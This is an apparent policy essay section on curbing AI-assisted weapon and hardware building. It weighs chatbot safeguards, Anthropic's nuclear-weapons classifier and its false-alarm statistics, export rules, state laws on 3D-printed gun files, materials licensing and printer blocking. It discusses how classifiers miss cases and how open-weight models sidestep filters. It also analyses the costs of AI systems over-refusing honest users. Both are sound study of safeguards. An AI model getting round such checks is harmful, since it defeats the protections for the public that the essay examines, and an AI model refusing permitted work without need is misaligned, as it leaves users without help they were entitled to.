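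## Controls on AI answers, technical data, machines and materials

Companies and legislators have to choose controls without good statistics on how much AI adds to the danger. They can restrict the answers AI systems give, how people share technical data, which machines can make parts, or who can buy materials. These controls affect different stages of a project, so one that makes it harder to build a nuclear weapon may do nothing to stop someone from building a high-voltage device at home.

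| Control | Stages it affects | Where it is weakest |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on AI answers | Specifying, designing, finding faults | Models that people run themselves |
| Export rules on technical data | Designing, fabricating | Information that is already public |
| Limits on printers and machine tools | Fabricating | Machines people already own |
| Licences for materials | Obtaining parts | Devices made from ordinary goods |

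The table leaves out the last stage, operating a device without getting hurt. Good safety advice helps with that stage, and an AI system that refuses to answer also withholds that advice.

### What the AI companies' frameworks cover

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework that links a model's abilities to the precautions the company will take. Anthropic (2026) calls version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, released in February, a voluntary framework for mitigating catastrophic risks. An earlier version set capability thresholds at which Anthropic had to strengthen its protections to a specified standard. The thresholds covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and AI that can do AI research on its own.

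The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical risks, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, and lists nuclear and radiological risks as a subject for further research. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and AI that speeds up AI research or undermines human control.

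None of these categories includes firearms, conventional bombs, precision machine tools or high-voltage equipment that could kill its builder. They would therefore not have covered the homemade bomb in the GAO tests.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's usage policies do forbid customers to use the companies' models to develop weapons, including conventional explosives, and the companies can enforce this through refusals and account bans. But these policies mostly restrict customers, whereas a framework commits the company to test its models for a dangerous ability and respond to the results. No comparable commitment requires a company to measure how much its model helps a novice build a pipe bomb or a gun.

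A policy on catastrophes can reasonably leave out hobby equipment such as a fusor, which endangers a household rather than a city. The case for leaving out conventional bombs is weaker, because one bomb can kill dozens of people and a lone attacker is far more likely to finish one than a nuclear weapon.

### A classifier for nuclear questions

Anthropic has published unusually specific figures for one safeguard, a classifier designed to detect conversations about building nuclear weapons. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that Anthropic developed the classifier with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency that maintains the US nuclear stockpile, and announced it on 21 August 2025.

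NNSA staff spent a year probing Claude for dangerous answers in a secure environment. They then gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish weapons development from discussions of nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The agency wrote the list so that sharing it with a private company would not reveal more sensitive secrets. Anthropic used it to build a classifier, an AI system that labels conversations much as a spam filter labels email. To test the classifier without reading customers' conversations, Anthropic generated hundreds of artificial prompts, and the NNSA checked whether they had been labelled correctly.

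Anthropic reports that the classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and classified 96.2% of all prompts correctly. All the errors were therefore missed weapons prompts, which made up 5.2% of the weapons prompts and 3.8% of the whole test. So about 73% of the test prompts must have been weapons prompts (3.8 ÷ 5.2).

Real traffic is very different from the test set. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that the test used more than 300 prompts. If the published results cover roughly that many, only about 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flags 3% of harmless prompts would have about a 9% chance of flagging none of those 80 (0.97⁸⁰ ≈ 0.09). The test was a good check of whether the classifier recognizes weapons questions, but it included too few harmless prompts to show that false alarms are rare.

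Anthropic found false alarms when it ran the classifier on a share of Claude's real traffic. During a period of news about the Middle East, the classifier flagged people who were only discussing events. A second tool, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly classified these conversations as harmless. The classifier also caught test prompts from Anthropic employees who didn't know it was running. That is encouraging, though the prompts were deliberately suspicious. Anthropic gives no detection rate for real traffic, which would be hard to calculate because nobody knows how many dangerous conversations the classifier missed.

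The same approach would be harder to apply to most hardware. Nuclear weapons work involves unusual subjects, and a government agency knows the warning signs. But a question about a high-voltage power supply can look the same whether it comes from a student, a repair technician or someone building a weapon.

### Ten malicious questions in a million

Suppose people ask an AI service 1,000,000 questions about hardware, and 10 are malicious. A filter catches 95% of the malicious questions and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. These numbers are invented.

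| | Asked | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious questions | 10 | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| Honest questions | 999,990 | about 5,000 | about 994,990 |

The filter flags about 5,000 honest questions along with 9 or 10 malicious ones, so only about one flag in 527 is correct. It still labels 99.5% of all questions correctly, but a filter that never flagged anything would score higher, at 99.999%. A single accuracy figure is therefore of little use for judging this kind of safeguard.

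Catching all the malicious questions would add only half a question to the total. The developers would instead have to cut the false alarm rate from one honest question in 200 to about one in 105,000 to make half the flags correct. A test with a few hundred prompts could not confirm a rate that low.

A second check can clear many of the wrongly flagged questions. If it clears 99% of them and keeps 95% of the malicious ones flagged, about 50 honest questions and 9 malicious ones remain. This assumes that the two checks make different mistakes. If both wrongly flag questions because of the same technical word, the second will clear far fewer honest questions. Anthropic's second tool may have helped because it had more context than the first.

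The harm from false alarms depends on how the company responds to them. One person spending two minutes on each question could review 5,000 flagged questions in about four working weeks, a job a large company could easily staff. Refusing to answer them all would leave as many as 5,000 honest users without an answer. Closing an account or calling the police after a single flag would be indefensible, because the user would almost certainly be innocent.

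### The cost of a refusal

In this example, the filter refuses about 526 honest questions for each malicious one it stops. If each refusal delays an honest user by an hour, users lose about 526 hours in total. That loss is justified if answering the malicious question would have led to someone's death, but the hours are wasted if the malicious user would have found the same answer with a search engine. A company therefore needs to know how much uplift its model provides before it can tell whether a refusal is worthwhile.

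Mistaken refusals also mostly affect people who work close to the hazard. A filter on high-voltage questions will rarely affect a novelist, but it may repeatedly block an electrician, an engineering student or someone who repairs X-ray equipment. Anthropic acknowledges that an overcautious system might refuse to help with nuclear engineering coursework.

Refusing can also make people less safe. Guides to fractal wood burning are still easy to find online, and a chatbot that won't discuss the craft can't warn people about its dangers. Claude's blunt advice about electrical sockets may have protected the student who built the fusor, but its help also led him to a more dangerous machine.

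A chatbot should usually answer questions about equipment that mainly endangers its builder. It can explain the hazards first, ask who will supervise, and recommend a safer project. Someone set on going ahead will at least have heard the warnings. A weapon endangers people who have not chosen to take part, and a more reliable design makes it more dangerous to them, so refusing to help with one is justified even if it inconveniences many honest users.

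Many questions fall between these cases because the same component can be used in a teaching laboratory or a weapon. A single question about a component reveals little about its purpose, so the service could judge the whole conversation. It could also give fuller answers to professionals who prove their identity. That would help many engineers, but it would do little for teenagers or retired hobbyists with no employer to vouch for them, who may need safety advice most.

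### Models that people can run themselves

A company's safeguards apply only to the models it controls. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machine decides whether a filter checks its answers. In December 2026 the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka estimated that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best closed ones.

If that gap holds, a closed model's refusal delays access to an ability by about three months for someone prepared to run an open-weight model. That can give developers time to fix a software flaw, but it is very little time to change a law or license a material. New York's rule on 3D printers, for example, will take about three years to come into force, and it may never do so.

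The gap in hardware skills may be larger or smaller than this general estimate. Running the largest open-weight models takes expensive computers, so many people will use them through a hosting company, which can add its own filter and keep records.

Developers could try to leave dangerous knowledge out of an open-weight model's training data. This is more promising for a narrow subject, such as how to make a particular virus more dangerous, than for equipment in general. To be useful to honest engineers, a model must be trained on the physics of electricity and the principles of machining, and it can then work out a good deal that nobody taught it directly.

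Safeguards on closed models still have some value because attackers don't always choose the tool that would hide them best. The Las Vegas bomber, for instance, used ChatGPT. Filters on the most popular services can stop or expose impulsive or careless people, but they protect much less against a patient group with its own computers and engineers.

### What export rules count as technology

Governments restricted technical information long before chatbots existed. The US Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations, which cover most dual-use goods, define technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use a product, or to do related work such as installing and repairing it. For many products on the control list, the restriction covers only the information that lets the product reach the performance level at which it is controlled. For example, a licence may be needed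 for the method that makes a machine tool unusually accurate, but not for instructions on painting its cover.

A transfer of technology can take any form, including a drawing, a computer file, a phone call or a training session. Sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country. The State Department has separate rules for technical data about weapons, and the Energy Department has rules for assistance to foreign nuclear programmes.

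The Commerce Department's rules generally don't apply to published information, which the public can get and pass on without limits. This includes information in library books, at open conferences and on public websites. Research that universities intend to publish is also largely exempt.

This exclusion exists partly because a licence can't stop a foreign engineer from reading a book that is already in the library, and partly because science depends on open exchange. Under a 1985 presidential directive, the government should classify federally funded basic research that it needs to keep secret and leave the rest unrestricted as far as possible. The US Constitution also protects speech, which makes it hard for the government to stop people from publishing.

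Since 2020, the Commerce Department has made an exception for some gun files, keeping control of those posted online that are ready to load into a machine and produce a firearm or its frame. The exception fits a difference between printed firearms and the lasers that Collins studied, since a machine can carry out a file without a skilled reader.

### When an AI combines public facts

An AI system can produce technical guidance that nobody has published, using only published facts. For example, a model could read papers on bearings, temperature control and measurement, then work out a design for a machine tool accurate enough to be on the control list.

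On one reading of the rules, the design is controlled technology, because the exclusion covers published information and nobody has published this design. The opposing argument is that the model transferred nothing controlled, because a competent engineer in any country could have done the same work from the same papers. This argument is more convincing for a routine calculation than for a design that would have taken a team of specialists years.

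It is also unclear whether the exporter would be the company, which runs the model but doesn't know what it will answer, or the user, who asks for the design but may be the foreign recipient. Licensing is designed for exporters who know what they are about to send, and a company can't apply for a licence for an answer that doesn't exist yet. Courts do not appear to have settled these questions.

The closest precedent is a 1979 case in which the US government sued *The Progressive*, a magazine, to stop it from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, said he had pieced it together from public sources and interviews. US law treats information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out. A judge blocked the article, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information,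 so no higher court ruled on it.

The same law could presumably apply to a design that an AI system works out, but it covers only nuclear matters. The case also shows how quickly a secret loses its legal protection once several people can reconstruct it. If a million people can use a model that can derive the same design, a court order against one of them won't keep the design secret for long.

### State laws on firearm files

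US states have gone further with files for printed guns. States Newsroom's *More states restrict 3D-printed firearms* reports that six states tightened their rules on printed or unserialized guns in the first half of 2026, and that some of the laws cover the digital files. According to *Gun Law Trendwatch* (2026), by the gun control organization Giffords, Washington's law bans distributing the code used to make a gun, and New Jersey's bans possessing it with the intent to manufacture one. A 2025 California law had already made it a crime to knowingly help someone make a gun illegally.

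New York also made it an offence to possess gun files with certain intentions, such as using them to make a gun. The intent requirement matters because a researcher, a reporter and a gunmaker may all have the same file. NRA-ILA (2026), the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association, objects that simply having digital files could bring harsh penalties. Giffords describes the law more narrowly, but the law's wording leaves some doubt. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, legislators reduced the offence from a felony to a misdemeanour and protected people who share a file and reasonably believe that the recipient won't print a gun illegally. EFF warns that this protection may not cover someone who merely possesses a file and plans to share it.

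Opponents also argue that files are speech. In February 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected that argument for purely functional code and ruled for New Jersey against Defense Distributed, the group that published the design for the first printed pistol. Barros Farrar, in *"Blueprint Blocking" is New York's New Battleground Against Ghost Guns*, treats it as an open question whether such code is speech or a firearm component.

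AI makes that distinction harder to apply. An explanation in ordinary English is much easier to defend as speech than a file that controls a printer. But language models can now turn a description of a part into a program that produces its shape. If they become reliable at this, a law that bans the file and permits the description will have less effect.

### Licences for materials

In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and most state governments license radioactive materials, under rules that depend on the amount. A household can own a smoke detector without a licence, while the holder of a large medical or industrial source has to check its employees' backgrounds and secure the material. Federal law also requires buyers of explosives to pass a background check and hold a licence or permit. The European Union restricts selling the public certain chemicals that can be made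 into explosives, and requires sellers to report suspicious purchases.

Such controls have an advantage over a chatbot's filter. A supplier can check a buyer's licence with the authority that issued it, whereas a chatbot usually has only the user's word. Refusing unlicensed buyers also inconveniences few people, because those with no professional need for a strong radioactive source rarely try to buy one.

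But a licence protects the public only if suppliers and regulators check it properly. In 2022 GAO reported that its investigators, using false pretences, had paid two companies for a dangerous amount of radioactive material. The investigators refused delivery when it arrived. Controls can also lapse, as they did in July 2023 when Congress let the main federal programme for securing high-risk chemical plants expire.

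### Controls on precision machines

Governments agree on lists of machine tools that need export licences, mainly through the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional arms and dual-use goods. The lists define these tools by measurable features, such as how accurately a machine positions its cutting tool and how many directions it can move in at once. A factory therefore needs permission only to buy the most precise machines.

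In the 1980s, a Japanese subsidiary of Toshiba and the Norwegian company Kongsberg violated the restrictions in these lists by supplying the Soviet Union with advanced milling machines and the controls for them. American officials said the machines helped it make quieter submarine propellers. The Soviet navy already had capable engineers, so it was limited by what it could fabricate, and better technical advice would not have changed that.

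Export rules mostly apply at borders. A buyer inside the United States can generally purchase a very accurate machine without a special licence. Aum Shinrikyo equipped its rifle factory by buying a company that already owned machine tools. Some manufacturers fit their most capable machines with sensors that detect when the machine is moved and lock it until the manufacturer approves the new location. This extends control past the first sale, but the sensors can't detect what the owner makes.

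### Printers that refuse to make guns

New York and California passed laws in 2026 that would require new 3D printers to check what is being printed and block attempts to make guns. A New York bill introduced in 2025 would instead have required a background check for anyone buying a printer capable of making a firearm.

| State | Measure | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New York | Blocking technology in new printers | Law, but the requirement waits for a working group |
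| California | Blocking technology in new printers | Law, but the requirement waits for an industry standard |
| Colorado | Ban on printing guns without a federal licence | Law |
| Washington | Ban on printing certain guns and on distributing gun files | Law |
| New Jersey | Ban on possessing gun files with intent to make a gun | Law |
| Minnesota | Limits on printing guns and on distributing files | Failed in the legislature |

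The New York law defines blocking technology as a system that won't start a job until an algorithm has checked the file (New York State Senate, *Firearm prevention technology requirements for three-dimensional printers*, 2026). The state may build a library of gun files, including scans of seized guns, for developers to use. *First-of-its-kind law in New York* (Lieb, 2026) describes one possible method, in which software compares each file's geometry with that of known gun parts and rejects files that are too similar. Julian Chultarsky, who works for a company that sells this kind of software, told Lieb that geometric search is mature enough to do this.

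Bill Decker of the Association of 3D Printing supports the laws but told Lieb "it's not going to work", because criminals will change their designs or print elsewhere. Rory Mir of EFF expects blocking software to reject harmless objects too. A pipe can look like a gun part, and an S-shaped wall hook can resemble a part that converts a semi-automatic weapon into a machine gun.

The invented example about chatbot questions applies here too. Suppose a printer checks 100 jobs a year and wrongly blocks 0.5% of them. Its owner would lose one job every two years on average, which a hobbyist might tolerate. Decker estimates that there are more than 3 million printers worldwide, which at that rate would wrongly block about 1.5 million jobs a year. A company that makes hydraulic fittings would probably have far more jobs wrongly blocked than average, because its products are mostly tubes.

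A printer also has less information than a chatbot, which can ask what a part is for. Many gun parts look like ordinary tubes, springs and blocks when seen alone. If the software sends files to an outside server for checking, businesses and artists risk exposing designs they want to keep private.

New York's definition of a printer includes any machine that cuts an object to shape from a digital file, so it seems to cover computer-controlled mills and lathes. A critic quoted in Techdirt's *New York’s New 3D Printing Law, As Written, Is Extremely Harmful* says that "we don't require lathes to phone home" and that the law should punish people who make illegal things. The objection has some force because these machines are basic equipment in thousands of honest workshops. Supporters would reply that prosecutors can act only after someone has made a gun, and that a gun without a serial number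 is hard to trace.

Neither requirement is certain to take effect. New York's working group must meet within 90 days of the law's effective date and has a year to make recommendations. The state then has nine months to write rules. If the group decides that blocking isn't feasible, the state doesn't have to write the rules unless the group later decides that it is. Lieb reports that the requirement would begin in 2029 at the earliest. Sellers who broke it would face a $5,000 fine per product.

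California's law depends on whether ASTM International, a private organization that writes technical standards, publishes one for blocking printers from making guns. CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026) shows that the state's Department of Justice has to start checking for that standard by July 2027. If ASTM has published it, the department gets two years to issue its own guidance or rules. If no standard exists by 1 July 2029, the department can stop checking. Earlier drafts had fixed deadlines, a state list of approved printers and a new crime of disabling the blocking technology in order to make guns, but legislators removed all three.

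It is also unclear how many machines California's law will reach. Everytown, the gun control group, says the law focuses on consumer printers, while Fabbaloo's *California’s AB 2047 3D Printer Bill Is Weakened* reports that the amended version also covers industrial machines. Existing machines are exempt (Morales, 2026, *California bill requiring 3D printers to block firearm printing becomes law*), so for years people will be able to print guns on older printers, just as someone refused by a chatbot can use an open-weight model.

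Gun groups have already sued over another part of New York's 2026 budget, in a case about pistols that owners can easily convert into machine guns (Vielkind, 2026, *Gun groups sue over NY law*). A challenge to the printer rule may have to wait until its requirements are known.

### How far physical controls can replace limits on AI

The best argument for physical controls is that they work regardless of where the builder got advice. Someone with a perfect bomb design from an unfiltered model still can't make a nuclear weapon without fissile material. In the first section's invented example, AI help with design and fault-finding raised a novice's chance of finishing eightfold, from 0.24% to 1.92%. A control on materials would cancel that gain if it cut the novice's chance of obtaining the parts from 60% to 7.5%. It would still work after a better model came out, as long as the model didn't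 help the novice find another route.

But better advice could provide that other route. A builder who can't get a controlled component might ask an AI system to redesign the device around one that anyone can buy. This probably matters little for fissile material, which has no ordinary substitute, but it could matter much more for electronics and machined parts, where several designs can do the same job. None of the published experiments has tested how well AI can do this kind of redesign.

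The main argument against relying on physical controls is that many dangerous devices can be made from ordinary goods. People make deadly high-voltage equipment from household appliances, and the student found a working high-voltage part for his fusor at a local shop. A government could license every transformer and vacuum pump, but nearly all the burden would fall on schools, repair shops and farms, much as a bad filter's false alarms mostly affect honest users.

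Physical controls are strongest for nuclear weapons and large radioactive sources, which need scarce materials. They are also useful for the most precise machine tools, which few companies make. They are weaker for conventional bombs because many of the ingredients have everyday uses, although licences and reports from sellers can still catch some buyers. For printed guns, the factory-made metal parts that many designs need are probably a better target than the printer, because a seller can recognize them without an algorithm.

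Regulators can license little of what goes into hobby equipment made from appliances and hardware-shop parts. This equipment mostly endangers the people who build it, and a clear warning from the chatbot they are already asking may protect them better than any control on what they can buy.
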